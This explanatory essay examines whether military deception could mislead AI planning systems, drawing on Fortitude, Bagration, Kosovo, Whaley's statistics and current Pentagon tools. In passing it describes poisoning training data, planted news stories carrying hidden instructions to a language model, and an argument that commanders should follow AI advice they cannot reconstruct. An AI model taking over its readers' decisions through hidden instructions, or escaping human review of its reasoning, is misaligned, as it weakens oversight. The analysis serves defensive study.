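# Strategic deception against AI military planners

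## What deception does and what an AI planner is

Military deception means misleading an enemy commander on purpose, so that the enemy acts, or fails to act, to the deceiver's benefit. Armies have practised it since antiquity. In 1944 the Allies invented an army group in south-east England, with its own radio traffic, dummy equipment and reports from double agents, and German commanders kept strong forces near Calais for six weeks after the real landing in Normandy. The deception misled a human staff, the officers who gather intelligence, estimate what the enemy intends and draft plans for a commander. Armed forces now give parts of that work to AI systems. Would a similar deception also mislead these systems?

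Nobody has publicly documented an army deceiving an enemy's AI system into a wrong campaign plan, so the evidence has to come from history, theory, simulation and related fields. How well that evidence applies depends on what a deception must achieve and which parts of the planning a machine does.

### Belief, action and benefit

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-13.4*, the American doctrine manual on deception, defines it by its result, which is that an enemy decision-maker acts, or refrains from acting, in a way that helps the deceiver's mission. Planners use a "see, think, do" method, asking whether the target sees the staged event, whether the target concludes that the observation is valid, and what the target then does. One sample objective in the manual is to make the enemy hold its armoured reserve where it cannot reach a particular line of attack for the first 36 hours.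 If the enemy believed the story but moved the reserve anyway, the deception would have failed.

Daniel, Herbig and colleagues (1980), in *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception*, a study for the CIA, describe the same three stages as goals, which are to condition the target's beliefs, influence its actions, and profit from those actions. They criticize people for often calling a deception successful when it has reached only the first goal. This criticism also applies to experiments on machines. If an image classifier labels a plywood tank as a tank, the deception has succeeded at the "see" stage, but it is still unknown whether any plan would have changed.

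The American manual also has terms that fit an AI system quite well. Information reaches the decision-maker through "conduits", and any point along the way that aggregates, summarises or slants it is a "filter". The "target" is the person with the authority to order the action. By these definitions, a model that advises a general is a filter, so the staged evidence has to survive the model's processing and then persuade the general. A model that could order the forces to move would itself be the target.

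### Hiding, showing and the two types of deception

The strategists J. Bowyer Bell and Barton Whaley held that a deceiver can do only two things, hide the real and show the false. Whaley counted three ways of doing each, which the U.S. Naval Institute's *Are We Deceiving Anyone?* (1989) sets out for naval officers. To hide something, a deceiver can mask it so that nobody detects it, repackage it as something else, or dazzle the observer with so many signals that the true one gets lost. To show something false, a deceiver can mimic a real thing, invent a new one, or use a decoy to draw attention elsewhere. Most operations combine several of these methods with a great deal of truth. The Joint Chiefs of Staff recommend a very high ratio of true to false indicators, because a story that is mostly true stands up to checking. So a planner that examined the reports one at a time would find nearly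 all of them genuine.

Deceptions also differ in the state of mind they aim to produce. Misleading deception makes the enemy certain of one wrong answer. Before invading the Soviet Union in June 1941, Germany passed off its build-up on the border as an exercise linked to the invasion of Britain, and benefited from Stalin's expectation that an ultimatum would come before any attack. Ambiguity-increasing deception leaves the enemy unsure which of several answers is right, so that it delays or spreads its forces. In 1943 the British covered the invasion of Sicily by threatening other plausible targets around the Mediterranean and simulating two postponements, and German officers later recalled confusion about both the place and the date. Daniel and colleagues treat the two types as ends of a continuum. Deceivers usually aim to mislead, since that brings the greatest advantage, but prudent enemy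 commanders keep some forces back for other possibilities, and a failed attempt to mislead often only confuses the enemy.

A machine has no state of mind in the ordinary sense, and computer scientists have had to restate the idea. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, put a probability distribution in place of belief. Their observer watches an agent move across a map and estimates which of several goals it is heading for:

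P(goalᵢ | moves) ∝ P(goalᵢ) × exp(Δᵢ)

Here P(goalᵢ) is the prior, the probability before any movement. Δᵢ is zero when the moves follow the best route to that goal, and grows more negative the further they fall short of it. One of their two deceptive agents considers only moves that bring it closer to its real goal and picks the one that leaves the observer most uncertain, as measured by the entropy H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. They tested the agents on a simple goal-recognition program and on 69 people who knew that deception was possible. The agents hid their goal better than an honest agent did, though the goal became clearer the longer they moved. This small path-finding task is much simpler than war, but it shows that the definitions also apply to a machine observer.

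The same measure, entropy, quantifies the difference between the two types of deception. Suppose a planner assigns probabilities to two possible landing beaches. Ambiguity-increasing deception pushes the probabilities towards 50 per cent each, where entropy reaches its maximum of one bit. Misleading deception might lead the planner to assign 95 per cent to the wrong beach, which gives an entropy of about 0.29 bits. The entropy would be the same with 95 per cent on the right beach, so a planner's confidence doesn't show that it has avoided deception.

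American doctrine matches the type of deception to the commander's temperament. The US Army's 2019 manual, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, recommends ambiguity against indecisive commanders who avoid risk. Against strong-minded commanders who accept risk, it recommends reinforcing what they already believe until they are "especially certain and very wrong". A model's closest equivalent to temperament is its prior and the rule that turns probabilities into a recommendation. An enemy who learned both would know which type of deception to try.

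### The planning chain

An AI planner is a model-based system that estimates what the enemy will do and proposes or chooses courses of action at the operational or strategic level. The operational level lies between strategy and tactics and turns strategic aims into coordinated action by many forces (Hochfellner 2026, *Operational Art In The Digital Age*). In practice, such a planner is a series of programs and people, and an invented army has to pass as real at every step.

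The first stage is collecting reports from satellites, drones, radio receivers, human agents and news services. Trained classifiers then label what the reports show. In the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main software for displaying the battlefield, computer-vision models find possible targets in live satellite or drone video and mark them with a yellow box, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. The label describes what the object looks like but doesn't show why it is there, which is usually what the deceiver is lying about.

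Fusion combines the labelled reports into one picture. US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to a press count that CSIS cites, and the number has since grown. The Pentagon's AI chief told Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. In October 2026 the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). More sources make a false army harder to stage, because more of them have to match the story. But a dummy division that gets into a shared picture reaches every staff using it at once.

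The next link uses a picture of where units are to estimate what they are about to do. Intelligence officers have always done this, and language models now help them. Thunderforge, a project that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced in March 2025, combines language models with simulations and agent-based wargames. Defense One (2025) listed its intended uses as campaign development, theatre-wide resource allocation and strategic assessment. The contractor is Scale AI, which also sells Donovan, a platform that lets staff question language models. Anduril's Lattice software supplies the sensor data, and DefenseScoop (2025) named the Indo-Pacific and European commands as the first users. The Pentagon has published little about how such a tool weighs conflicting reports, or whether it assigns any probability to the enemy having staged them. That gap matters more than any other in the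 chain, because the Germans in 1944 had plenty of reports but misinterpreted them.

Then come the courses of action, the alternative plans that a staff draws up and compares. The best-described example is COA-GPT, an experimental system from the US Army Research Laboratory, which Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, examines in detail. It works in four steps:

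1. The commander or staff give a language model the mission and the situation as text and images, along with military doctrine.
2. The model writes several courses of action within seconds, and people can correct them in ordinary language.
3. A simulation plays each one out and scores it: plus ten for destroying enemy forces or seizing key terrain, minus ten for losing a friendly unit or having it retreat, with separate counts of casualties on each side.
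4. The commander decides.

Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, objects that the system treats the exact position of every unit as known. This is a serious weakness against deception. If the fused picture contains a division that does not exist, the simulation treats it as real, and the highest score may go to the plan that best defends against it. Search programs, which play out long sequences of moves and keep the best one, have the same weakness when they start from a false position. They became famous for playing chess and Go, where both players see the whole board.

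### How much the machines may decide

A person makes the final choice in every official account of these tools. When the Department of War (the Pentagon) announced its Agent Network in June 2026, it described AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. It said the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". The trade publication MeriTalk reported that the agents work under human supervision and that their tasks include operational planning as well as targeting. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) noted continuing concern about the power and governance of such agents. The U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* describes the aim as human decisions at machine speed. Russia is working on a command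 system that analyses intelligence, generates battle plans and picks the best one, according to a Saratoga Foundation report that Gallitelli cites. No armed force has publicly said that it lets software choose a campaign plan.

The tools also differ a good deal in maturity. Maven is in daily use. Thunderforge began as a prototype, which the Indo-Pacific Command planned to try in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff face a simulated enemy, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise*. Scale AI now claims in an advertisement, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, that its agents make planning 36 per cent faster. Even if the figure is right, it measures the speed of planning, not the quality of the plans.

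Knowing who has formal authority may not help a deceiver much, though. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, discusses claims that American forces struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, and raises the concern that modern militaries are trading deliberation for speed. Some officers want to go further. Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, argue that advanced AI should shape operational and strategic command decisions even when commanders cannot follow its reasoning, provided that several independently built systems agree. If a general approves a plan without being able to reconstruct the argument for it, the general is still formally the target, but in practice the deceiver has to convince the model.

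### Will there still be surprise?

Writers disagree about how sensors and AI will affect deception. Some expect them to make surprise nearly impossible. Christian Brose, head of strategy at Anduril, which sells such sensor systems, has written that hiding will become "far more difficult, if not impossible". Gary Corn quotes him in *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War* but describes the opposite trend, in which generative AI produces fake messages, voices, and radar and heat signatures cheaply enough to flood an enemy's machines. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, has also argued that AI may thicken the fog of war. A third view is that deception will survive but will have to fake different things. Two US Army officers, Mark Askew and Antonio Salinas, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, advise planners to accept that the enemy will see their forces and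 to try to influence how the enemy and its AI interpret them. They point to Cannae in 216 BCE, where the Romans could see nearly all of Hannibal's army and still walked into his trap.

The main question is whether seeing better leads to better judgement of intent. Brose's prediction is about the "see" stage, where it may well be right, while Askew and Salinas are talking about the "think" stage. Their example supports their argument about human commanders. They also claim that AI tools struggle with events unlike their training data, which is plausible, but they don't test this claim and it may soon be out of date.

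### Staged events and tampered data

Deception differs from tampering, which changes the enemy's system through its training data, software or stored records. In a deception, every part of the system can work as its makers intended. The camera takes an accurate photograph of a plywood tank, and the receiver records a real transmission from an empty field. Data poisoning, the planting of corrupt examples in a model's training data, is tampering, but Corn lists it alongside spoofed signals and camouflage. Chinese military writers on "counter-AI" warfare also tend to discuss such attacks together.

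Tampering requires access to the enemy's system, often long before a war, whereas the enemy only has to see a decoy such as a plywood tank. A tampered classifier makes mistakes on genuine evidence, so its owners have some chance of catching the tampering by testing the classifier on cases where they know the truth. A sound planner would pass those tests and could still be fooled by a staged army. The law may also treat tampering and deception differently. Corn notes that under the Oslo Manual, an expert restatement of the law of war, anyone who takes control of an enemy weapon system becomes responsible for how it is then used. He finds it much harder to argue that corrupting an enemy's decisions amounts to control.

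Some cases are close to the line between deception and tampering. A paint pattern that makes a classifier mistake a truck for a bus would not fool a human, but it counts as deception because it is an object in the world. A planted news story that misreports a troop movement is also deception, but one with hidden instructions to the language model reading it is tampering, because the instructions take over the software. The hardest case is an army that stages the same harmless exercise every spring until the pattern enters the enemy's training data. This is conditioning, or repeating something until the enemy stops reacting to it. It is still deception, even though the pattern ends up inside the model, because the deceiver never touched the enemy's system.

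## How deception fooled human staffs

Assessing whether a machine would be easier or harder to deceive than a human staff requires knowing how human staffs have fared. The record is unusually good because historians can compare the deceivers' plans with their victims' captured files, but they still disagree about how much difference the most famous deception made.

### A false army group

Fortitude South was the Allied plan to mislead Germany about where the invasion of France would come in 1944. Before the landing, it had to keep German attention on the Pas-de-Calais, the French coast nearest to England, and suggest a date about 45 days later than the real one. Afterwards, it had to make Normandy look like a diversion, so that the German Fifteenth Army would stay on the coast north-east of the Seine and wait for a main attack there.

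*Strategic Deception* (Donovan, 2002), a study for the US Army War College, describes the methods used. The deception centred on the First US Army Group, supposedly waiting in Kent and Essex under General George Patton, whom German officers respected from North Africa and Sicily. MI5's own account, *Agent GARBO*, describes the force as eleven non-existent divisions. Donovan also counts eleven, but his list includes the US 4th Armored and 35th Infantry Divisions, which were real and fought in France that summer. The deception was mostly about where such units were and what they were waiting to do. Real officers also commanded the fictitious units, because German intelligence kept files on Allied generals and unknown names would have looked odd.

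Radio operators then simulated the army group's daily routine with scripted messages about readiness, supply, leave and pay, sent in a code the Germans could easily break. The military police reported drunken soldiers in coastal towns. Allied bombers destroyed some German listening posts and deliberately spared others. Stoves smoked in empty tent cities, and landing craft made of wood and canvas floated on oil drums in the harbours. German guns shelled a fake oil depot near Dover.

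The inflatable dummies may not have mattered much. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *D-Day's Bodyguard of Lies* (2024) mentions continuing doubts that German observers ever saw them. Allied officers who studied captured German records after the war concluded that the Germans had fought the battle of Normandy largely on the basis of reports from two agents.

Some of the evidence that misled the Germans was genuine. Rundstedt, the German commander in the west, noticed that the Allies had dropped twice as many bombs around Calais as around Normandy, and on 29 May he reported that the main landing would come at Calais. The British also sent home a sick prisoner, General Hans Cramer, after driving him through the real invasion forces in south-central England. His escorts let him think he was in the south-east, and he couldn't check because Britain had taken down its road signs in 1940. He then gave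 Hitler an accurate report of what he had seen, except for the location.

On the night of the Normandy landing, small boats with radar repeaters headed for the coast to the north-east while aircraft dropped metal foil above them, and German radar operators saw what looked like two large fleets. Other aircraft dropped dummy parachutists. According to Irregular Warfare Initiative, when German soldiers found the dummies, General Hans Speidel, Rommel's chief of staff, lowered the level of alert, which left his men less ready for the real landing. The dummies therefore helped the Allies even after the Germans recognised them as decoys.

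### Garbo and the message of 9 June

The more important of the two agents was Juan Pujol, a Spaniard whom the British code-named Garbo. He had talked German intelligence into hiring him as a spy in England, but sent his first reports from Lisbon with the help of a guidebook. From 1942 he worked with an MI5 officer, Tomás Harris. By 1944 the two had invented 27 sub-agents and written 315 letters averaging 2,000 words.

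MI5 spent most of that time earning the Germans' trust in its double agent Garbo. In November 1942 one of his invented agents reported a convoy leaving the Clyde in Mediterranean camouflage. The report was true and pointed to the coming landings in North Africa, but the letter, despite its early postmark, arrived too late to be useful. Garbo's German handlers replied, "we are sorry they arrived too late but your last reports were magnificent". MI5 planned another true but late warning for D-Day. Garbo was to tell the Germans at three in the morning on 6 June that the troops were embarking, but the German radio operator missed the appointment. Garbo scolded the Germans for it, and his standing with them rose.

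Three days later Garbo sent the message that the whole network existed to deliver. It took 122 minutes to transmit, according to a history of Fortitude quoted in Coldspur's *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios (Part 8)*. Direction finders would have had ample time to locate a real spy's transmitter, yet the Germans didn't ask how he had got away with it. Kelly's *The piece of paper that fooled Hitler*, written for the BBC, reproduces the text from a decrypted German signal. Garbo reported that strong forces in eastern and south-eastern England had taken no part in the landing. He called Normandy a "red herring" meant to tie down German troops, and expected the critical attack in the Pas-de-Calais. He added that 75 divisions had been in England before the invasion.

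At the end of May, Hitler told the Japanese ambassador that the Allies had over ninety divisions in Britain. Irregular Warfare Initiative puts the Allied landing force at 37. The two figures don't count quite the same thing, but the error was roughly twofold. It made the rest of the story believable, because a staff that knew the true total would have seen that the Allies could not mount a second invasion of the same size.

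### Knowing what the enemy believed

The British and Americans could watch the deception work because they were reading their enemies' coded signals. Decrypted German traffic supplied the intelligence the Allies called Ultra, and American codebreakers read the Japanese diplomatic code. Washington therefore learned that Hitler had told the Japanese ambassador he expected feints against Normandy or the Netherlands and the main attack at Calais. Edmondson (2020) argues in *Deception Through Perception* that Hitler was the right target because he had the authority to hold the reserves back.

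The decrypt of 9 June shows that Garbo's handler in Madrid sent the warning to Berlin and wanted a senior officer, probably General Alfred Jodl, to see it. Kelly presents the decrypt as proof that the Germans had been fooled, but it doesn't prove that on its own. The Allies had to use other signals and the movements of the divisions to learn whether Berlin believed the warning.

The Germans' questions and replies were also informative. While he was still working alone in Lisbon, Garbo tried to find out whether German submarines were refuelling in the Caribbean by having one of his imaginary agents offer to set up a submarine base in Venezuela. The same agent was later used as bait to find out whether the Germans wanted a spy in Northern Ireland.

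### What the Fifteenth Army did, and why

At the beginning of July, almost four weeks after the landing, the Fifteenth Army still had eighteen divisions between the Seine and the Schelde. *The Enemy*, a chapter of the US Army's official history, records that the army had sent only a few divisions to Normandy and had received replacements for them from Norway and Denmark. Meanwhile, the German command stripped Brittany of troops, took six divisions from southern France and brought an SS armoured corps from Russia. Rundstedt had decided by about 20 June that Normandy was the main effort, according to Donovan, and asked for most of the Fifteenth Army, but the high command refused. On 8 July Hitler was still telling his commanders that a second landing was probable. According to the official history, the deception worked through June and most of July, a more cautious judgement than MI5's claim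 that the deception held 21 divisions throughout July and August.

The boldest claim for Fortitude is that it halted German reinforcements bound for Normandy. Thames & Hudson's *GARBO* (2026), an extract from a book by Mark Dunton of the British National Archives, describes how the high command released the 1st SS Panzer Division and Fifteenth Army units for Normandy on 8 June, and how the movement stopped after Garbo's message reached Hitler. The order of events fits this claim, but it doesn't show that the message was the only cause, since Hitler and his staff had expected a second landing before they read it.

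Mary Kathryn Barbier's *D-Day deception* (2009) argues that the invasion could have succeeded without any deception. HistoryNet summarises two of her reasons. Allied bombing had damaged the French transport network so badly that the German Fifteenth Army probably couldn't have reached Normandy in time. The Germans had also always expected a landing at Calais, so the double agent Garbo could at best strengthen a belief they already held.

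The transport argument is only partly convincing. Bombing might have made an order to move fail, but the high command never gave the general order Rundstedt wanted, and it was calling in divisions from much farther away over the same damaged railways. However, the Allies had destroyed every Seine bridge below Paris, which was a particular problem for an army stationed across the river.

Barbier's second reason is stronger. Calais offered the shortest crossing and the shortest road to the Ruhr, and the Germans also thought the Allies would have to attack the V-1 missile sites there. According to *The Enemy*, German intelligence rated Patton's troops as capable of only a diversionary effort, but the staff still expected a major landing at Calais.

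The confusion also had other causes. *German Defense Measures, 1944*, from another volume of the official history, describes how the high command came to fear a series of attacks around the edge of Europe, partly because of the real landing at Anzio in January. In March it cancelled a plan to send eight divisions to France as soon as the invasion began. Still, the chapter calls uncertainty about Allied intentions a relatively small part of Germany's troubles, next to the demands of the Russian front. Fortitude seems to have created neither the German expectation of a landing at Calais nor the German weakness in France. It probably prolonged that expectation for several weeks after the Normandy landing, when the evidence on the beaches should have ended it.

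### Bagration

The Soviet offensive in Belarus that summer, Operation Bagration, depended much less on agents. It used maskirovka on a large scale, the Soviet doctrine of planning concealment, imitation, decoys and disinformation as part of an operation. The target, Army Group Centre, held a long bulge of the front east of Minsk. The German staff reasonably expected the main blow farther south, because the Red Army had won its great spring victories in Ukraine and most of its tank armies were still there. Earl Ziemke's *Stalingrad to Berlin* (1968), the US Army's history of the German retreat in the east, reports that in May the German intelligence branch for the eastern front forecast that the sector north of the Pripyat marshes would stay quiet.

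The Soviet high command hid one thing and showed another:

- **Hidden:** the movement into Belarus of more than 400,000 men with about 3,000 tanks and 10,000 guns. Trains and columns moved at night, and the new units kept radio silence. Troops at the front dug defences in plain sight, and army newspapers wrote about defence. Sergei Shtemenko, then the General Staff's chief of operations, recalled in his memoirs that only five people knew the whole plan.
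- **Shown:** an offensive in the south. On 3 May the high command ordered the 3rd Ukrainian Front, an army group, to stage a build-up of eight or nine rifle divisions with tanks and artillery north of Chișinău in Moldova. The order called for dummy tanks and guns, with movement among them, and for real anti-aircraft batteries and fighter patrols to protect them. A second group of armies staged a smaller show near the Baltic.

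The real guns around the false tanks were the clever part, because no one would expect an army to defend plywood.

The Germans saw some of the build-up in Belarus. Army Group Centre's own officers grew worried in June, but the high command took the activity for preparations for a secondary attack. *Soviet Military Deception in the Second World War* (David Glantz, 1989) gives the German estimate as about 140 division equivalents and three tank corps opposite the army group, with 400 to 1,100 tanks. The true figures were about 168 division equivalents and eight tank or mechanised corps, with more than 5,200 tanks and self-propelled guns. The staff undercounted the infantry by only a sixth but missed at least three-quarters of the armour, which was the best sign of where the main blow would fall.

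Because of this mistake, the German high command had moved an armoured corps from Army Group Centre to its southern neighbour at the end of May. By Ziemke's count, the move removed 88 per cent of the army group's tanks. The attack opened on 22 and 23 June, and Soviet troops entered Minsk on 3 July. Army Group Centre lost about 28 divisions and more than 300,000 men in what many historians regard as the worst German defeat of the war.

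Deception doesn't fully explain the Soviet success, since the Red Army also had a huge advantage in numbers and Hitler forbade timely retreats. The German forecast was partly right. In mid-July the Red Army did launch a great offensive in western Ukraine, with the tank armies that the Germans had been watching, but the Germans had wrongly expected it to be the first attack.

### Decoys alone in Kosovo

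In 1999 the Yugoslav army used decoys without building a larger false story around them. NATO bombed Yugoslavia for eleven weeks to force its troops out of Kosovo, and its pilots mostly stayed above about 4,500 metres to avoid anti-aircraft fire. Serbian soldiers hid their vehicles in woods, barns and villages and set out imitations. A *Newsweek* investigation published in May 2000 described artillery made of black logs on old truck wheels, and a false bridge of plastic sheeting that NATO aircraft hit repeatedly while the real one stood nearby.

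When the bombing stopped in June, the Pentagon announced that it had destroyed about 120 tanks. NATO then sent a team to look at the ground. Its review, published in September, started from 181 reported strikes on tanks and sorted them like this:

| Finding | Strikes |
|---|---|
| Accepted as successful | 93 |
| Repeat hits on the same vehicle | 19 |
| Hits on decoys | 9 |
| Not enough evidence | 60 |

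The team found only 26 wrecks, and some of these were self-propelled guns that NATO counted as tanks. *Newsweek* reported that only 14 were actual tanks. NATO answered that the Serbs had towed other wrecks away. That is possible, but the army that left Kosovo in June still had well over 200 tanks.

Hiding the real vehicles probably did more to save them than the decoys did, although people often tell this story as a triumph for decoys. Reviewers traced nine of the strikes in the table to decoys, and hiding probably mattered more even if many of the 60 uncertain cases were decoys too, since a burnt plywood tank leaves little behind. NATO wasted bombs on the decoys and got a false idea of its progress, but the decoys didn't mislead its commanders about anything larger or change the campaign, and Belgrade gave up Kosovo anyway. Fortitude and Bagration left whole German armies in the wrong place,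 because the false objects there supported a story about what the enemy intended.

### How often deception works

Three cases can't show how reliable deception is. Barton Whaley, who worked out the six ways of hiding and showing, tried to count. A summary of his results introduces *Deception*, by Davis and Grabo, a paper that two American warning analysts presented to military planners in 1972. Whaley examined 168 battles in 17 wars between 1914 and 1968:

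| | 50 battles with intense surprise | 50 battles with no initial surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker far exceeded its goals | 17 | 1 |
| Attacker was defeated | 1 | 30 |

Deception was the main cause or a significant factor in 82 per cent of the strategic surprises and 57 per cent of the tactical ones. Whaley credited only four of 61 strategic surprises to passive security measures alone. He concluded that planning a deception makes surprise eight times more likely.

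Whaley's 82 per cent is the share of surprises that involved deception, but a deceiver wants to know the share of deceptions that produce surprise. The figure represents 50 successful deceptions among 61 surprises. If armies tried another 50 that failed, the success rate was one in two, and if they tried another 450, it was one in ten. Whaley's sample does include battles without surprise, which helps, but histories of battles are unlikely to record a deception that the enemy never noticed or that planners dropped when an operation was cancelled. Successful deceivers also tend to write about their successes afterwards. Generals who plan elaborate deceptions may be better prepared in other ways, so some of the victories might have come anyway. Whaley's figures are good evidence that surprise helps and that deception is a common way to achieve it, but poor evidence of how likely any particular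 deception is to succeed.

### Why the staffs were fooled

Deception most often worked because it fit what the victim already believed. *Deception Maxims* (1981), a CIA study that drew rules for deceivers from history, psychology and game theory, calls this Magruder's principle: it is usually easier to strengthen an existing belief than to change one. In 1862 the Confederate general John Magruder held Yorktown, Virginia, with about 13,000 men against a much larger Union army. He repeatedly marched the same troops in view of the enemy, and the Union commander, George McClellan, who already tended to overestimate his opponents, settled into a month's siege. In 1944 Hitler already expected the Allies to land at Calais, and the German staff in the east already expected the main Soviet attack in Ukraine. Edmondson finds the same pattern in 1973, when Egypt used repeated exercises along the Suez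 Canal to prepare an attack that Israel believed Egypt was unwilling and unable to make. An existing belief also changes how people read later evidence. When six divisions came ashore in Normandy, with more behind them, German commanders took the landing as a sign that the real invasion would happen somewhere else.

Deceivers also need to control what the enemy sees. The *Maxims* include a rule named after R. V. Jones, Britain's wartime chief of scientific intelligence. Deception gets harder as the victim gains channels of information, but each channel the deceiver controls makes the story more convincing. By 1944 the British believed they controlled every German agent in the country. Agents, radio intercepts and air photographs all agreed about Patton's army. This looked like independent confirmation to the Germans, but the same few offices in London had arranged nearly all of it. Rommel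 came closest to seeing through the deception. He noticed that the Allies sometimes let German aircraft fly over south-eastern England but drove them off fiercely farther west. In late May he argued from this, and from the weak defences in Normandy, that the Allies would land there.

Rommel drew an inference about the channel itself, which few staffs do when a source has served them well. Davis and Grabo give an example from 1968, when the Soviet Union covered its preparations for invading Czechoslovakia by announcing military exercises. Its earlier announcements had always been accurate, so American analysts reported the exercises as real, and some went on describing them in reports written after the invasion. In this simple case of conditioning, each true announcement made the false one easier to believe, whether or not the Soviet Union had planned it that way.

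Feedback mattered because it let the deceivers correct their story while there was still time. The Allies could check whether Hitler believed in Patton's army, but the Germans had no reliable way to find out whether Garbo's agents existed.

Time pressure also helps a deceiver, though less obviously, because commanders under attack have to decide before the evidence is complete. In June 1944 waiting looked like the safe choice. If Rundstedt stripped Calais and a second landing came, Germany could lose the war in the west in a week, whereas the damage from waiting needlessly would build up slowly. The Allies therefore didn't need the Germans to be certain. Belief in a 30 per cent chance of a second landing might have been enough to hold the Fifteenth Army at Calais, which is one reason it is hard to tell how firmly the Germans believed the story.

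The staff's internal quarrels made all this worse. *The Enemy* describes a high command that ran the war in the west but had no intelligence section of its own and relied on the army's. Rundstedt wanted to hold a central reserve until he knew where the main landing was, while Rommel wanted the tanks on the beaches. Hitler never properly chose between them. Rundstedt's plan was more vulnerable to Fortitude because it depended on identifying the main attack, the judgement the Allies were trying to corrupt. Disagreement was also risky. In early July Hitler dismissed Rundstedt, and then the armoured commander Geyr von Schweppenburg, who had started a report criticising the "tactical patchwork" in the west.

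The German intelligence staff may have deceived itself. Alexis von Roenne, who headed German intelligence on the western armies, accepted most of the false divisions. Back to Normandy's *Alexis Baron von Roenne* claims that he inflated Allied strength on purpose because he hated the Nazi regime. That page is a weak source for so serious a charge, and he may simply have been credulous or cautious. If the claim were true, the 1944 overestimate would be partly the result of sabotage, and Fortitude would deserve slightly less credit for it.

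Davis and Grabo also blame inexperience, since few analysts have ever lived through a real deception. Warning crises are rare and happen in different parts of the world, so the people who handle one have seldom worked on the previous one. Davis and Grabo considered the average American analyst of 1972 almost totally unprepared. Information scientists were already proposing Bayes' theorem as a remedy, and salesmen were offering computers. Davis and Grabo did not object to either, but they wanted analysts to study past deceptions first, which they noted would also be cheaper.

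## What the planner sees and what can be faked

German intelligence officers in 1944 worked mainly from agents' letters, intercepted radio traffic and some air photographs, and the British had arranged much of what reached them. An AI planner can draw on hundreds of sources, and no deceiver could arrange them all. But it can use only what someone has turned into data, and that data often arrives already combined, without showing where each item came from.

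An assessor therefore starts with the planner's channels, the routes by which information reaches it, and asks who controls what appears in each one, how much a convincing fake would cost, and what other evidence would contradict the fake. The costs below are rough judgements, since armies don't publish them.

| Channel | Who controls it | Cost of a convincing fake | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
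| Imagery | States and companies own the cameras; the deceiver controls only the scene | Moderate, rising with the number of dummies and the time they must last | Images from other dates; missing tracks, fuel and supplies |
| Radar and heat | The planner's side owns the sensors; the deceiver controls the object | Low for one object | A second type of sensor; what the object does next |
| Radio emissions | The deceiver, almost entirely | Low | Troops who never appear in images |
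| Phone and commercial data | Network operators and data companies | Low for one phone, high for an army | Travel, purchases and deliveries that don't fit |
| Open-source text | Anyone with an account | Close to nothing | The date and identity of the first publisher |
| Human agents | The agent, or an enemy service that has turned the agent | Traditionally, years of work | Other agents; watching the agent |

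*Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, proposes judging AI command systems partly by "representational fit", roughly how well the system's picture matches the real situation. A picture can match the situation and still mislead about an adversary's intent.

### Imagery

Only states with satellites used to have good pictures from space. Now anyone can order commercial images that show details about 30 centimetres across, writes Mulligan, a RAND researcher and former CIA officer, in *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026). In 1944 the British could use fighters to control which German reconnaissance aircraft got home, but a modern deceiver has to assume that cameras will photograph the dummies repeatedly, at times the deceiver didn't choose.

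Software can compare each new image of a site with every earlier one, while a human staff has time to study only a few sites closely. The software should flag a camp where nothing moves for a week, or where tanks have left no tracks, if someone has set it to look for these signs. But a staff can draw on knowledge that never entered the database, such as an officer's memory of how a particular enemy unit normally parks its vehicles.

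Deceivers can now also fake a picture of a tank instead of building a decoy. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (Meier, 2025), a report for the Swiss defence procurement agency, describes how an army could publish pictures of rocket launchers in places where it has none, so that the enemy overestimates how many it owns. The army could also hide one revealing genuine photograph among thousands of false ones. In the most serious scenario, which Meier presents as hypothetical, hackers slip artificial satellite images into the commercial supply that an enemy buys. That would be tampering, because it requires breaking into the enemy's supply chain. Meier judged that people still had to check each picture for realism, which limited how many an army could produce. Image generators have improved since then, so that limit has probably weakened.

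### Radar, heat and the drones over Ukraine

The best figures on decoys against modern sensors come from Ukraine. Russia sends cheap unarmed drones along with its armed Shaheds, with reflectors that make them look similar on radar. In February 2025 the Ukrainian Air Force's spokesman, Yurii Ihnat, said that half the drones were decoys (Romanenko, 2025, *Ukrainian Air Force reveals tactics of Russian drone attacks on Ukraine*). He later gave their share as about 40 per cent (Ukrinform, *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*). Estimates for 2026 are a little lower, at 30 to 40 per cent of the roughly 7,000 launches expected in May (Militarnyi, 2026, *OSINT*) and 35 to 40 per cent in large attacks (Frontliner, *Over 8,000 drones a month*).

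Russia uses decoys because they cost far less than the missiles fired at them. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) puts a decoy at under $10,000 and a Western surface-to-air missile at several hundred thousand to several million dollars. Suppose a salvo of 100 drones contains 40 decoys, and the defender fires one $500,000 missile at each decoy. The defender spends $20 million to destroy objects worth at most $400,000. Ukraine's Sting interceptor drone costs about $2,500, which would cut the defender's cost to $100,000 if every interceptor hit. At those prices it is worth shooting at every drone, and decoys lose most of their financial advantage.

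Decoy drones can distort a planner's estimates. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) reports that Russia launched 5,131 drones that month, of which the Ukrainians classed 3,065 as strike drones. A planner that took every launch for an armed drone would overstate the month's armed attack by two-thirds, and might then misjudge Russia's production or stocks. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German foundation that worked from Air Force reports, had the same total but put the decoys' share at 38 per cent. Anokhin's figures imply 40 per cent, a difference of more than 100 drones.

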